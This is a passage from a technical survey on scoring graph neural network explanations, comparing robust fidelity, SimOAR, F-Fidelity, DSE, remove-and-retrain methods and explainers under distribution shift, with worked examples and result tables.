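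The MNIST column also lists two explainers, with recalls of 43.98 and 44.39, in the wrong order. Recomputing the agreement from the published averages gives 13 of 15 pairs for OAR and all 15 for SimOAR, so SimOAR did better on that dataset. With so few pairs, one close result can noticeably change the value.

Another of their experiments avoids the size problem in Zheng and colleagues' test. They sampled random connected subgraphs with a fixed number of edges, varied how many of those edges belonged to the motif, and checked whether each score rose with recall. The OAR and SimOAR scores rose much more consistently than the others, while the removal and DSE scores fell among the subgraphs with the highest recall. This is better evidence that partial deletion helps than a comparison in which the explanation shrinks as it gets worse.

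Individual explanations are harder to rank than explainers' averages. On four node-classification datasets, their agreement with recall was 0.44 to 0.56 for OAR, 0.43 to 0.54 for SimOAR and 0.30 to 0.41 for ordinary removal. If these are also shares of agreeing pairs, OAR is close to the 0.5 that chance would produce without ties. Ties in recall lower that chance level, so OAR may still be somewhat better than chance. But a small difference in score is not a good reason to choose one explanation of a graph over another.

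SimOAR is fast, taking 0.65 to 1.03 milliseconds per graph, compared with 1.16 to 1.78 for OAR and 0.10 to 0.15 for ordinary removal. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, robust fidelity with 50 samples took 4 to 17 times as long as ordinary fidelity. In the slowest case, the GCN on MUTAG, scoring the set of explanations took about five minutes instead of one minute.

### Later tests

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, tested robust fidelity again, this time on images, time series and text. They added increasing amounts of noise to explanations from a good explainer and checked whether each score ranked the noisier versions lower. They compared versions of equal size, from 5% to 95% of the input. Ideally, the correlation between Fid⁺ and the noise level would be −1. On the image dataset CIFAR-100, with explanations from the gradient method SmoothGrad Squared, robust Fid⁺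 reached −1.00 and ordinary Fid⁺ −0.68. With Grad-CAM explanations, the values were 0.20 and 0.81, so the robust version was better, but its correlation was still positive. On another image dataset, robust Fid⁺ reached −1 with both explainers.

They give two reasons why robust fidelity can fail. Some networks are unreliable even after a small change, and deleting 10% of a very large explanation is still a large change. Their own score also caps the number of deletions, and they compute it after training the network further on randomly masked inputs.

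In *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) found a more serious weakness. They tested scores on explanations they knew to be unfaithful, whereas earlier tests had compared scores with ground truth or with deliberately damaged explanations. They used self-explainable GNNs, in which one part of the network selects a subgraph and another predicts the label from it, and trained them to select irrelevant nodes while still predicting accurately.

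In the synthetic dataset RBGV, the label depends on whether a graph has more red or more blue nodes. Every graph also contains one isolated green node and one isolated violet node. The selecting part counts the red and blue nodes, then returns the green node as the explanation for one class and the violet node for the other. The classifying part only has to recognise the colour. This explanation encodes the answer but does not show how the network found it.

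For each explanation, Azzolin and colleagues tried up to 50 of the changes that each score allows. A sufficiency score rejected the explanation if any change altered the prediction, and a necessity score rejected it if any change left the prediction the same. A good score should reject all of these explanations. The table gives the range over three types of self-explainable network. SST2P consists of sentences represented as graphs, with punctuation marks as the planted explanation.

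| Share rejected | RBGV | MNIST superpixels | MUTAG | SST2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Fid⁻ | 12–32% | 65–93% | 21–70% | 8–51% |
| Robust Fid⁻ | 0–11% | 99% | 70–75% | 4–14% |
| Robust Fid⁺ | – | 61–75% | 61–65% | – |
| EST | 48–49% | 100% | 94–97% | 49–62% |

Robust Fid⁻ did well on images and fairly well on molecules, but failed almost completely on RBGV and SST2P. Deleting edges does not change the number of red and blue nodes, so a score computed only by deleting edges cannot detect that the network is counting them. Robust Fid⁺ could not be computed on those two datasets because the planted explanations were isolated nodes with no edges to delete. Azzolin and colleagues did not test SimOAR, but they place it in the same family as robust Fid⁻, and it should fail on RBGV for the same reason.

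EST, the score proposed by Azzolin and colleagues, measures the largest change in the output found among subgraphs that contain the explanation and any selection of the remaining nodes and edges. It rejected about half of the planted explanations on RBGV with 50 attempts and about 65% with a larger budget. But EST loses the main advantage of partial deletion, because some of the subgraphs it tests are far from the training data. It can therefore reject a faithful explanation merely because the network responds badly to an unusual graph. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they consider rejecting a faithful explanation less harmful than missing a deceptive one. That is reasonable for an audit, but less so for comparing two honest explainers.

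The problem can occur without deliberate manipulation. A network called DIR, trained normally on SST2P but limited to very small explanations, often selected punctuation and common function words. EST rejected 50% of its explanations, while robust Fid⁻ rejected only 14%. On the same dataset, a network called GSAT returned the entire graph as its explanation, and EST, ordinary Fid⁻ and robust Fid⁻ all rejected 0% of its explanations.

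One alternative is to change node features instead of edges. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) computes fidelity by shuffling the features of the masked nodes within each graph and averaging over ten shuffles. This keeps the graph's structure but can create chemically impossible molecules, so the paper uses the scores only to compare explainers under the same procedure.

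### Choosing the settings

**Deletion rate.** $\alpha_1=0.1$ and $\alpha_2=0.9$ are a sensible starting point. Zheng and colleagues tried rates from 0.1 to 0.9 with a GCN and found that these settings agreed best with edit distance. On Tree-Cycles, the correlation for Fid⁺ had the wrong sign once $\alpha_1$ exceeded 0.2. A user without ground truth can delete random edges from held-out graphs at several rates and choose the highest rate at which accuracy barely falls. If the order of two explainers changes when the rate moves from, for example, 0.05 to 0.1, their ranking is not reliable.

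The *F-Fidelity* paper describes a version of robust fidelity that removes a fixed number of elements, $\lfloor s\alpha_1\rfloor$ for an explanation of size $s$. At $\alpha_1=0.1$, this number is zero for any explanation with fewer than ten edges, so the nitro group would always get a Fid⁺ of 0. Deleting each edge independently avoids this. Dividing the resulting Fid⁺ by the probability of deleting at least one edge makes it easier to interpret, because it gives the average drop among the altered samples. In the nitrobenzene example, that average is 0.07/0.19 ≈ 0.37.

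**Large explanations.** Deleting edges at a fixed rate can remove too many when the explanation is large, so *F-Fidelity* caps the total number of deletions. It replaces $\alpha_1$ with $\min(\alpha_1,\ \beta|E|/s)$, where $|E|$ is the number of edges in the graph and $\beta$ is the largest share that may be removed. For a 150-edge explanation in a 200-edge graph, $\beta=0.05$ allows ten deletions and lowers $\alpha_1$ from 0.1 to 0.067. The limit $R$ in SimOAR also caps deletions, but it must be high enough that the number allowed doesn't round to zero. With $R=0.03$, SimOAR would delete nothing from nitrobenzene, and every explanation would get the same score.

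**Number of samples.** Zheng and colleagues found that the average score over a dataset was stable with 10 to 100 samples per graph. Scoring a single small explanation requires more samples. With ten, there is a 12% chance that none alters the nitro group, which would give a score of exactly 0. With 50, the standard error in the nitrobenzene example is about 0.02, compared with a score of 0.07. Very small explanations don't need sampling, because the exact score for two bonds requires only three altered graphs. Six edges require 63, which is about the default number of samples. For SimOAR with one deletion, nitrobenzene has only 12 possible altered graphs, so a user can run them all.

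Di Mauro and colleagues recommend reporting how edges were removed, which class's score was measured, whether that score uses a probability or the network's raw output, and whether the evaluator removed directed edges or whole bonds. For the scores in this section, the report should also include the deletion rate, the cap, the number of samples and the size of the explanations. The most useful addition is the score of a random explanation of the same size, because it shows how much the network's output changes when the deleted edges have no special importance.

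## Scoring an explanation by completing the graph or retraining the network

Partial deletion keeps the altered graphs close to the data, but it never tests an explanation subgraph apart from its original surroundings. To do that, an evaluator can either generate new surroundings for the subgraph, so that the network receives a full graph, or delete everything the test requires and train the network further until it can handle the result. Both options add a second trained model to the evaluation, and that model can change the score.

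### The causal argument for completing the graph

Wu and colleagues proposed deconfounded subgraph evaluation (DSE), which scores an explanation by the network's average output on completed graphs. They justify it with a causal diagram, in which an arrow means that one variable influences another:

$$G\rightarrow G_s\leftarrow D\rightarrow Y,\qquad G_s\rightarrow Y$$

$G$ is the input graph, $G_s$ is the explanation subgraph and $Y$ is the prediction. $D$ is the distribution shift, an unobserved variable that combines the training data, the network's weights and the explainer's algorithm. In the diagram, $D$ influences both which subgraph the explainer selects and what the network outputs for it. This makes $D$ a confounder, which can make the subgraph and the prediction correlated even where one does not cause the other.

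The usual remedy is to compare cases with the same value of the confounder, but nobody can measure $D$. Wu and colleagues therefore use the front-door adjustment, a method from the causal theory of Judea Pearl. It requires a mediator, a variable that carries the whole effect of the cause and that the confounder does not influence directly. Their mediator is the completed graph $G_s^*$, so the path becomes $G_s\rightarrow G_s^*\rightarrow Y$. The effect of setting the subgraph to a particular value $g$ is then

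$$P(Y\mid do(G_s=g))=\sum_{g^*}P(g^*\mid g)\sum_{g'}P(Y\mid g^*,g')\,P(g')$$

The outer sum runs over the completed graphs $g^*$ that could surround $g$. The inner sum averages the prediction for each completed graph over all subgraphs $g'$ in the data.

A conditional variational graph autoencoder generates the completed graphs. Its encoder computes a random vector for each node from the full graph and the subgraph, and its decoder uses each pair of vectors to compute the probability of an edge between the two nodes. Wu and colleagues delete random edges from real graphs and train the generator to restore them. A second loss gives graphs of the same class similar vectors. A third comes from a discriminator, another network trained to distinguish generated graphs from real ones, while the generator is trained to produce graphs that the discriminator classifies as real.

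In one example, a network classified a film review as negative, and the explanation contained words such as "weak" and "n't funny". Given the explanation alone, the network assigned the negative class a probability of only 0.385. The DSE score, averaged over 50 completed graphs, was 0.913.

### Six explainers in order

Wu and colleagues ranked six explainers by the ordinary removal score and by DSE, then compared both rankings with a reference. For MNIST superpixels and TR3, their dataset of 3,000 trees with a house, cycle or crane motif, the reference was precision, the share of an explanation's edges that belong to the ground truth. Graph-SST2, which represents film reviews as graphs, has no ground truth, so 70 volunteers each answered ten questions, drawn from 32 reviews, about which explanation was best.

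| Dataset | Reference | Rank correlation: removal | Rank correlation: DSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TR3 | Precision | 0.011 | 0.943 |
| MNIST superpixels | Precision | −0.142 | 0.943 |
| Graph-SST2 | User study | 0.657 | 0.714 |

With six explainers, a correlation of 0.943 means that only one neighbouring pair is in the wrong order. About one random ordering in 120 would score at least that high. A correlation of 0.714 is less impressive, since about one random ordering in 15 would reach it. The gain over removal on Graph-SST2 is too small to count as evidence for DSE.

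The large gain on TR3 is over a weak baseline. The network classified many different fragments as "cycle", so explainers of very different quality got removal scores of about 33%, and almost any score that varied with quality would have done better. The gain on MNIST superpixels depends on small differences. All six DSE scores lie between 10.77% and 12.27%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. Two of the explainers differ by 0.01 percentage points, so their order could easily change in another run.

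DSE scores still correlated only weakly with the precision of individual explanations. For GNNExplainer's explanations on MNIST superpixels, the correlation rose from −0.11 to 0.17, which Wu and colleagues call the most notable improvement.

Fang and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on DSE, later compared it with recall and got less favourable results. They used a partly different set of explainers, and DSE did better than removal on only one of four datasets, TR3. On MNIST superpixels, GNNExplainer had the highest recall but the lowest DSE score, although it had ranked first by DSE in the original study.

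### How much of the gap the generator closes

If a network relies on the motif, it should recognise the motif in a completed graph about as well as in a real one. On TR3, the network's average probability for the right class was 0.438 for the true motif alone, 0.603 for the completed graph and 0.958 for the original. The generator therefore closed

$$\frac{0.603-0.438}{0.958-0.438}=\frac{0.165}{0.520}\approx 32\%$$

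of the gap. On MNIST superpixels, the probability rose from 0.408 to 0.552, compared with 0.982 for full graphs, which closes 25% of the gap. Adding edges at random closed 3% and 7%, so the generator does learn something useful, but most of the shift remains.

Part of the remaining gap may be legitimate, because the network may use cues in the original surroundings. But the generator is also limited, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, because it can add edges only between nodes of the explanation subgraph. If that is literally true, a nitro group could gain only a bond between its two oxygens and could never become part of a molecule like nitrobenzene. The researchers also found that some completed sentences were ungrammatical and attribute this to limited training data.

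For Graph-SST2, the measure of plausibility was the average log-likelihood under a density model fitted to the vectors of training graphs. It was 24.0 for random subgraphs, 45.8 for their completed versions and 35.3 for real graphs. Completed graphs that score higher than real ones may be too close to the average graph. Even random completion scored 38.8, more than real graphs, so this measure cannot establish that a completed graph is realistic.

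### A fixed network has nothing to deconfound

A more basic problem with the causal argument is that the removal score is already the exact causal effect of setting the input to the nitro group. After training, a network is a fixed function whose output depends only on the graph it receives, so the output for this input is $f(\text{nitro group})$, however the explainer chose that group. $D$ can influence the output only through the network's weights, and it cannot be a confounder because those weights are the same for every graph in the evaluation.

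The front-door formula leads to the same conclusion. Once the network receives a completed graph $g^*$, its output does not depend on which subgraph the generator started from, so $P(Y\mid g^*,g')=f(g^*)$. The probabilities $P(g')$ sum to 1, and the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{DSE}(g)=\sum_{g^*}P(g^*\mid g)\,f(g^*)$$

This is the plain average over completed graphs. FIDO, an earlier method for images, uses the same average, and Wu and colleagues call that average biased because it lacks the inner sum. For a fixed network, the inner sum should make no difference. Estimating this sum from samples can still change the result, because a completed graph never occurs together with a subgraph it does not contain.

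DSE therefore measures how the network classifies plausible graphs that contain the explanation, rather than correcting the removal score. This measure is often more useful, but it depends on the generator, so a user should report it as an average over that generator's graphs and not as an unbiased causal effect.

### When the generator adds the cause itself

Fang and colleagues give an example in which even this average is misleading. Chlorine does not make the molecules in the Mutagenicity dataset mutagenic, but in their example, molecules with chlorine also carry an amino group, which does. A generator that has learned this pattern tends to add an amino group when it completes a fragment that contains chlorine.

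Suppose the network ignores chlorine and gives a molecule a 0.9 probability of being a mutagen if it has an amino group and 0.1 if it does not. If the generator adds the amino group to 80% of its completed graphs, the chlorine explanation scores

$$0.8\cdot 0.9+0.2\cdot 0.1=0.74$$

A fragment that leads to an amino group in only 30% of cases would score 0.34. Neither fragment affects the network at all.

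Fang and colleagues attribute the problem to generators that inherit biases from the data. But even a perfect generator would have this problem, because the two groups really do occur together and it would reproduce that pattern. DSE measures both how the network uses a subgraph and what the subgraph implies about the rest of the graph. A user can separate the two by finding the structure the generator adds most often, then averaging separately over the completed graphs with and without it. In the example, the averages would be 0.9 with the structure and 0.1 without it, whether or not the molecule contained chlorine.

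The design of the DSE generator increases this risk. Its encoder takes the full graph as input, and the loss that gives graphs of the same class similar vectors implicitly encodes the class. Without that loss, the improvement on TR3 fell from 0.165 to 0.068. Class information may help the generator build realistic surroundings, but it may also help it add further evidence for the class. The check suggested earlier for ProxyExplainer also works here. If completed versions of random edge selections also get high scores, the generator is supplying the evidence.

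Wu and colleagues also describe a version of DSE for necessity, which removes the explanation and then completes the graph. If the generator added the cause, it would be an even greater problem in this version, because filling in missing edges might restore the nitro group that the evaluator had just removed.

### Remove and retrain

The second option leaves the damaged input as it is and changes the network. It began with image classifiers, when Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The method works as follows:

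1. Use an explainer to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked share, for example 10% or 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall in accuracy means a better explainer.

After retraining, the altered test images resemble the new network's training images. Hooker and colleagues measured the effect of this by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs. The original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but networks retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from unfamiliar inputs, not missing information.

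They also tested the method on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information, and deliberately used the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed these features, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they had removed all 12.

On real images, three common explainers (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop) were no better than a random ranking and often worse. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy gradient estimates, did much better than random.

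### GInX-Eval for graphs

Amara and colleagues adapted ROAR to graphs in GInX-Eval. They remove the top share $t$ of edges from every graph by hard removal, then fine-tune the existing network on the altered training graphs instead of training a new one. The GInX score is the resulting error rate:

$$\mathrm{GInX}(t)=1-\text{test accuracy after removing the top share } t$$

A second score, EdgeRank, measures whether the most informative edges come first:

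$$\mathrm{EdgeRank}=\sum_{t=0,\,0.1,\ldots,\,0.8}(1-t)\big(\mathrm{GInX}(t+0.1)-\mathrm{GInX}(t)\big)$$

For example, EdgeRank is 0.5 if accuracy falls from 100% to 50% when the first tenth of the edges is removed, and 0.1 if the same drop happens only as removal goes from 80% to 90%.

The text describes fine-tuning the pretrained network at each level, but the printed algorithm overwrites the network each time, so later levels start from an already altered network. Restarting from the original network is safer when implementing the method, because the scores at different levels then do not depend on each other.

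The explainers' masks also limit which removal levels are meaningful. If an explainer gives a non-zero score to only 20% of the edges, removing 30% means picking some edges arbitrarily. Amara and colleagues therefore compare explainers at a level close to the size of the ground truth, which is 10% for MUTAG and BA-HouseGrid, 20% for Benzene, and 30% for BA-2Motifs and MNIST superpixels.

### Removing the uninformative edges first

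Amara and colleagues validated the method on BA-HouseGrid with three artificial explainers. "Truth" ranked the motif edges first, "Inverse" ranked them last, and "Random" assigned random scores. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell for all three, even when the removed edges carried no information about the label. With fine-tuning, it fell sharply for Truth after 10% of the edges were removed, began to fall for Random after 20%, and did not fall for Inverse. On MUTAG, accuracy for Inverse also fell without fine-tuning but not with it.

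This control is worth using in any removal test. If removing edges known to be uninformative lowers accuracy, the drop comes from damage to the graph rather than the loss of evidence. The control requires a ground truth, which a synthetic dataset with a similar structure can provide.

### When random edges do as well as the truth

In the main comparison, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion, RCExplainer and PGExplainer were no better than random, while GNNExplainer, PGMExplainer, D4Explainer and GSAT were competitive with both Random and Truth. These results contradict the paper's ordinary fidelity scores, which always placed the gradient methods and Occlusion above GNNExplainer and PGMExplainer. However, the paper is inconsistent about RCExplainer and PGExplainer, which it also describes as performing well on the GInX score but ranking edges poorly.

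More seriously, Random lowered accuracy about as much as Truth on every dataset with a ground truth except Benzene. If the correct explanation cannot clearly beat random edges, an explainer's failure to beat them is weak evidence that the explainer is poor.

Amara and colleagues suggest that random removal hits a few motif edges and that damaging those is enough. This is plausible for BA-2Motifs, where removing 30% of a graph's 26 edges, or eight edges, leaves a six-edge house intact only 8% of the time. The suggestion doesn't explain the result on MUTAG, where removing three of 30 bonds at random leaves a two-bond nitro group intact 81% of the time. The fine-tuned network could probably classify many molecules without the labelled groups, since it was still 85% accurate after losing half the edges at random, compared with about 91% originally. On MNIST superpixels, accuracy changed by only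 about one percentage point under any removal. The node features contain each patch's position and brightness, so the network hardly needs the edges, and the test cannot separate good explanations of the edges from bad ones.

Repeated evidence could be one reason some explainers did worse than random. Each graph in BA-HouseGrid contains two to five motifs. If an explainer identifies one complete house, removing it would leave the other houses intact and hardly change accuracy, whereas random removal damages several houses at once. A correct explanation can therefore score lower than random edges.

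Removal can also leave traces that reveal the label. Zheng and colleagues call this information leakage, which Rong and colleagues had identified in ROAR in 2022. For example, removing the two bonds of the nitro group in nitrobenzene leaves a nitrogen attached only to the ring. Ordinary molecules in the dataset have no such nitrogen, so a network trained on the altered graphs can learn that it marks a former nitro group. Accuracy then stays high, so the correct explanation gets a low score.

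### Which network the score describes

Retraining creates a network that may use different evidence from the original. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they test is not the one the explainer explained. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on image explanations, similarly describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset.

The biased network in Zhao and colleagues' experiment relied heavily on the base graph, although the motif determined the label. A faithful explanation would therefore name edges of the base graph. If an evaluator removed those edges from every graph and fine-tuned the network, it could learn to use the motifs instead and remain accurate. GInX-Eval would then rate the faithful explanation as uninformative. The network has plenty of time to change in this way, because Amara and colleagues allow fine-tuning for up to 200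 passes over the data, as many as in the original training.

A clear fall in accuracy suggests that the removed edges included some of the evidence the original network used, as Hooker and colleagues argue. If that evidence were still intact, the fine-tuned network could normally keep using it. When accuracy does not fall, the edges may have been irrelevant, or the network may have learned to use other evidence instead. GInX-Eval is therefore better at confirming that an explainer finds useful edges than at showing that it does not.

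The score also measures accuracy against the true label, so it does not test whether an explainer can account for the network's mistakes. And because it describes a whole dataset, users cannot judge a single explanation by it.

### Training towards the explanation

*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* reverses the procedure. Instead of removing the explanation, it trains a new network to concentrate on it, by penalising the gradient of the prediction with respect to nodes outside the explanation. It then tests the network on graphs from a different range of sizes or chemical properties. The explanation-generalization score (EGS) is the percentage improvement over a network trained without this penalty:

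$$\mathrm{EGS}=\frac{\text{accuracy with guidance}-\text{accuracy without}}{\text{accuracy without}}\times100\%$$

The idea is that a true cause of the label still predicts it when the rest of the data changes. Across 11,200 trained networks, ground-truth guidance usually helped. For attention networks, the gains in the main results ranged from 0.01% to 10.58%. The smallest gains mean little because each reported value is the best result from three test sets, and noise alone tends to make the best of three positive. For GINs, ground-truth guidance reduced accuracy in two of the four settings on Fluoride-Carbonyl.

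The comparison of explainers is even weaker, because the method reduces each explainer's output to one representative pattern and marks every node that matches it. On a synthetic dataset with triangles as motifs, this pattern was often a path of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere. This left no nodes to penalise, so many explainers scored zero. EGS may help find causes in the data, but it is not evidence about what the original network relies on.

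### F-Fidelity: fine-tuning once

Zheng and colleagues designed F-Fidelity to avoid both label leakage and retraining the network for every explainer. They fine-tune one copy of the network on inputs with randomly chosen elements removed, up to a fixed share $\beta$. They then compute robust fidelity on this copy, again removing at most $\beta$ of the elements. The removals during fine-tuning don't depend on any explainer, so they cannot leak the label through its choices, and the same copy can be used for every comparison.

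Their tests cover images, time series and text, but not graphs. The table adds ROAR and F-Fidelity to the earlier comparison of ordinary and robust fidelity on explanations with increasing noise. It gives the correlation between noise and the necessity score for explanations from SmoothGrad-Squared (SG-SQ) and Grad-CAM on two image datasets. The ideal correlation is −1.

| Score | CIFAR-100, SG-SQ | CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | Tiny ImageNet, SG-SQ | Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM |
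|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fidelity | −0.68 | 0.81 | −0.69 | −0.97 |
| ROAR | −0.66 | 0.99 | −0.83 | 0.63 |
| Robust fidelity | −1.00 | 0.20 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −0.60 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM explanations on CIFAR-100 in almost exactly the reverse of the correct order, even though it retrains the network for each set of explanations. Zheng and colleagues attribute its poor results to leakage and possible convergence problems. Fine-tuning improved on robust fidelity in only one of these four cases. Fine-tuning also helped on Boiler, a machinery time-series dataset, where the correlation for the sufficiency score (ideally +1) was 0.86 for F-Fidelity, 0.53 for robust fidelity and 0.22 for ordinary fidelity.

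On text, ordinary fidelity already ranked the explanations almost perfectly. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the network's accuracy after randomly removing different shares of the input. If accuracy barely changes, ordinary fidelity is enough. The same test is easy to run on graphs, but it should include removals as large as those used to compute fidelity and, ideally, remove connected pieces as well as scattered edges.

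F-Fidelity can also help choose the size of an explanation. Suppose six edges matter and the limit is two deletions. If the explanation contains only those six, both deletions remove important edges. If it contains six others as well, only one deletion does on average, so the necessity score falls. Zheng and colleagues prove that this score rises up to the true size and eventually falls beyond it, assuming that the explainer ranks the elements correctly and that the fine-tuned copy handles the removals as well as the best possible classifier would.

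The score still describes a copy of the network trained with random deletions, not the original. This training encourages the copy not to depend on any single edge, so it may rely on more of the graph than the original does. Before using the scores, an evaluator should check how often the two networks agree on unaltered graphs and exclude the graphs on which they differ.

Random edge deletion may also be a poor way to train the evaluating network for some graphs. *RAW-Explainer* (2025), a method for knowledge graphs, uses an auxiliary network to evaluate explanations and notes that earlier methods train such networks by dropping edges uniformly. Explanations in knowledge graphs are usually confined to the neighbourhood of a few entities, so they do not resemble graphs whose edges have been dropped uniformly.

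### What each method costs

The methods need different amounts of computation, mainly because they require training different numbers of networks. The table assumes eight explainers, one dataset and one type of network. It also assumes ten removal levels and five random seeds for GInX-Eval, and EGS's published design for molecules.

| Score | Training runs | Can it score a single explanation? |
|---|---|---|
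| DSE | 1 generator, with its discriminator | Yes |
| F-Fidelity | 1 fine-tuned copy | Yes |
| GInX-Eval | 400 | No |
| EGS | 800, including those without guidance and with ground truth | No |

If the network can be trained and its accuracy falls after small random deletions, F-Fidelity is the suitable score that requires the least computation. If accuracy does not fall, robust fidelity on the original network is better because it needs no copy of the network. Neither score can detect a network that ignores edges and only counts node types, as in Azzolin and colleagues' experiment.

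Completing the graph is worthwhile when the user wants to know how the network responds to an explanation in new surroundings. DSE is fast once trained, taking about 2 milliseconds per graph in Fang and colleagues' tests, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary removal. But a learned generator is often unnecessary. For synthetic data, the program that made the dataset can attach the motif to a new base graph. For molecules, a user can search the dataset for real molecules that contain the explanation and average the network's output over them. This search cannot produce an implausible graph, and it lets the user compare molecules with and without a suspected second cause, such as the amino group. It works only if the explanation appears in enough molecules.

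GInX-Eval makes sense for choosing an explainer that many people will use, or for checking whether a benchmark's ground truth contains information a network needs. At the fine-tuning times Amara and colleagues report for a GIN, 50 runs take about 20 minutes per explainer on BA-2Motifs and three hours on MNIST superpixels. They recommend GInX-Eval for validation, not routine scoring. The Truth, Random and Inverse controls are best run first, because testing eight explainers is pointless on a dataset where Truth and Random give the same result.

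## Explaining predictions on graphs from a shifted distribution

In the tests so far, the input graph resembled the training data and only its altered versions did not. A network in use also receives graphs that are themselves unlike its training data, such as molecules larger than any it was trained on. An explanation can then go wrong either because the network relies on a pattern that no longer predicts the label or because the explainer fails to find what the network relies on.

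An explanation can be correct even when the prediction is wrong, as Zhao and colleagues' biased network illustrates. Suppose that houses usually appeared on trees and cycles on ladders in its training data, and the network now receives a cycle on a tree. If it predicts "house" because of the tree, a faithful explanation consists of tree edges. This explanation differs from the ground truth, since the motif determines the label, but the user can see from it why the network failed. *SCL-GNN* applies explanation methods to measure how relevant each node feature is to the predicted label, then uses the results to fine-tune the trained network so that it relies less on spurious correlations.

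### Explainers fitted to old graphs

PGExplainer and similar methods train a second network to produce masks, so they can fail on new graphs even if the network being explained does not. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Comprehensive and Prerequisite-Free Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* that explainers fitted to the training data return unrelated explanations when the input comes from a different distribution. GNNExplainer and gradient methods do not have this weakness because they learn nothing from other graphs.

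Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that an explainer should be faithful beyond the training distribution and account for wrong predictions there, because shifted inputs are common in practice and designers need to know why errors occur. Other researchers hold that an explainer has to be faithful only on the training distribution. The first position is stronger, since a user most needs an explanation when a prediction may be wrong.

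They also argue that methods that keep explanations close to the training data make the problem worse on shifted inputs. This is plausible for any method that relies on a generator. If the training graphs have wheels and trees as base graphs and the new input has a path, a generator trained on the old graphs will tend to surround the motif with something like a wheel or a tree. The network's output on the completed graph then reflects the motif's effect in those surroundings, but the user wants to know its effect when it is attached to a path.

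Their own explainer, OPEN, divides the training graphs into "environments" by clustering them on structure and node features. For each environment, it trains a generator that samples subgraphs and learns from the explained network's predictions on them. The sampling widens the range of graphs that the explainer has learned from, but OPEN assigns each new graph to the nearest cluster, even if the graph is far from all of them. OPEN's encoder uses node vectors that the explained network computes, although Zhang, Wang and colleagues say that OPEN needs no access to the network's internals.

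Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Explanation Reliable*, add a warning signal instead. Their method, ConfExplainer, gives each edge of an explanation a confidence between 0 and 1. During training, it mixes the explanation $G'$ with a graph of random edge weights $G_r$ according to the confidences $C$:

$$\tilde G=C\odot G'+(1-C)\odot G_r$$

An edge with confidence 1 keeps its weight, while an edge with confidence 0 becomes noise. The network has to predict the label from $\tilde G$, so low confidence on an edge it needs makes its prediction worse.

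A second loss is meant to align confidence with correctness, but its design is questionable. If $\hat y_i$ is the explainer's probability for edge $i$, $y_i$ the true value and $C_i$ the confidence, training minimises $C_i(\hat y_i-y_i)^2$ for correctly classified edges and $-C_i(\hat y_i-y_i)^2$ for the others. If an edge outside the motif gets a probability of 0.95, the explainer is badly wrong, yet this loss is lowest when the confidence is 1. The confidence score may therefore measure how close the explainer's probabilities are to 0 or 1 more than how often it is right. The confidence model also learns from the same graphs as the explainer, so a distribution shift can make both unreliable.

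### Networks that predict from a selected subgraph

Another way to handle distribution shift is to replace the network with a self-explainable GNN. Its detector scores edges or nodes to select a subgraph, and its classifier predicts the label from that subgraph.

The claim that such networks are robust is based on the assumption that each graph consists of a causal part $C$, which determines the label $Y$, and a spurious part $S$, which depends on the environment. $C$ is called the invariant subgraph because $P(Y\mid C)$ is also assumed to stay the same in every environment, while the relation between $S$ and $Y$ may change. A classifier that receives only $C$ should therefore keep its accuracy under shift.

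DIR and GSAT, both from 2022, are early examples. DIR keeps a fixed share of each graph and looks for a selection that predicts the label equally well when the rest of the graph changes. During training, it imitates such changes by manipulating the network's internal vectors. GSAT limits how much information the selection carries. As *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* summarises it, GSAT minimises

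$$\mathrm{CE}(Y,\hat Y\mid G_s)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_\theta(G_s\mid G)\,\|\,Q(G_s)\big)$$

where $Q$ keeps every edge with the same fixed probability $r$. If $r=0.5$, an edge with a probability of 0.5 adds nothing to the penalty, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.37. The detector therefore has a reason to raise an edge's probability only if the edge improves the prediction. Irrelevant edges stay near $r$, not near zero, so they still reach the classifier.

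Results under shift are mostly disappointing. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) tested GSAT and two later networks designed to find invariant subgraphs, LECI and CIGA. The table compares their scores on shifted test graphs with the scores from ordinary training. The ordinary-training scores for Motif and Coloured MNIST come from Gui and colleagues' benchmark, so small differences in those rows mean little.

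| What changes at test time | Dataset | Ordinary | LECI | CIGA | GSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New type of base graph | Motif | 68.7 | 72 | 42 | 57 |
| Larger base graphs | Motif | 51.7 | 41 | 43 | 51 |
| New colours | Coloured MNIST | 28.6 | 26 | 23 | 25 |
| Longer sentences | SST2 | 80 | 83 | 76 | 79 |
| Smaller chemical assays | LBAPcore | 70 | 71 | 69 | 70 |

LECI is the only method that ever beats ordinary training by more than a point, and its lead on Motif depends on whether a software bug is fixed. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues fixed it so that both directions of an edge get the same score. Without the fix, LECI reached 82 with new base graphs and 54 with larger ones.

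On SST2 and LBAPcore, the detectors of LECI and GSAT gave nearly every edge the same score, so these networks selected effectively no subgraph and behaved much like ordinary GNNs. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues suggest that these tasks depend on information from the whole graph.

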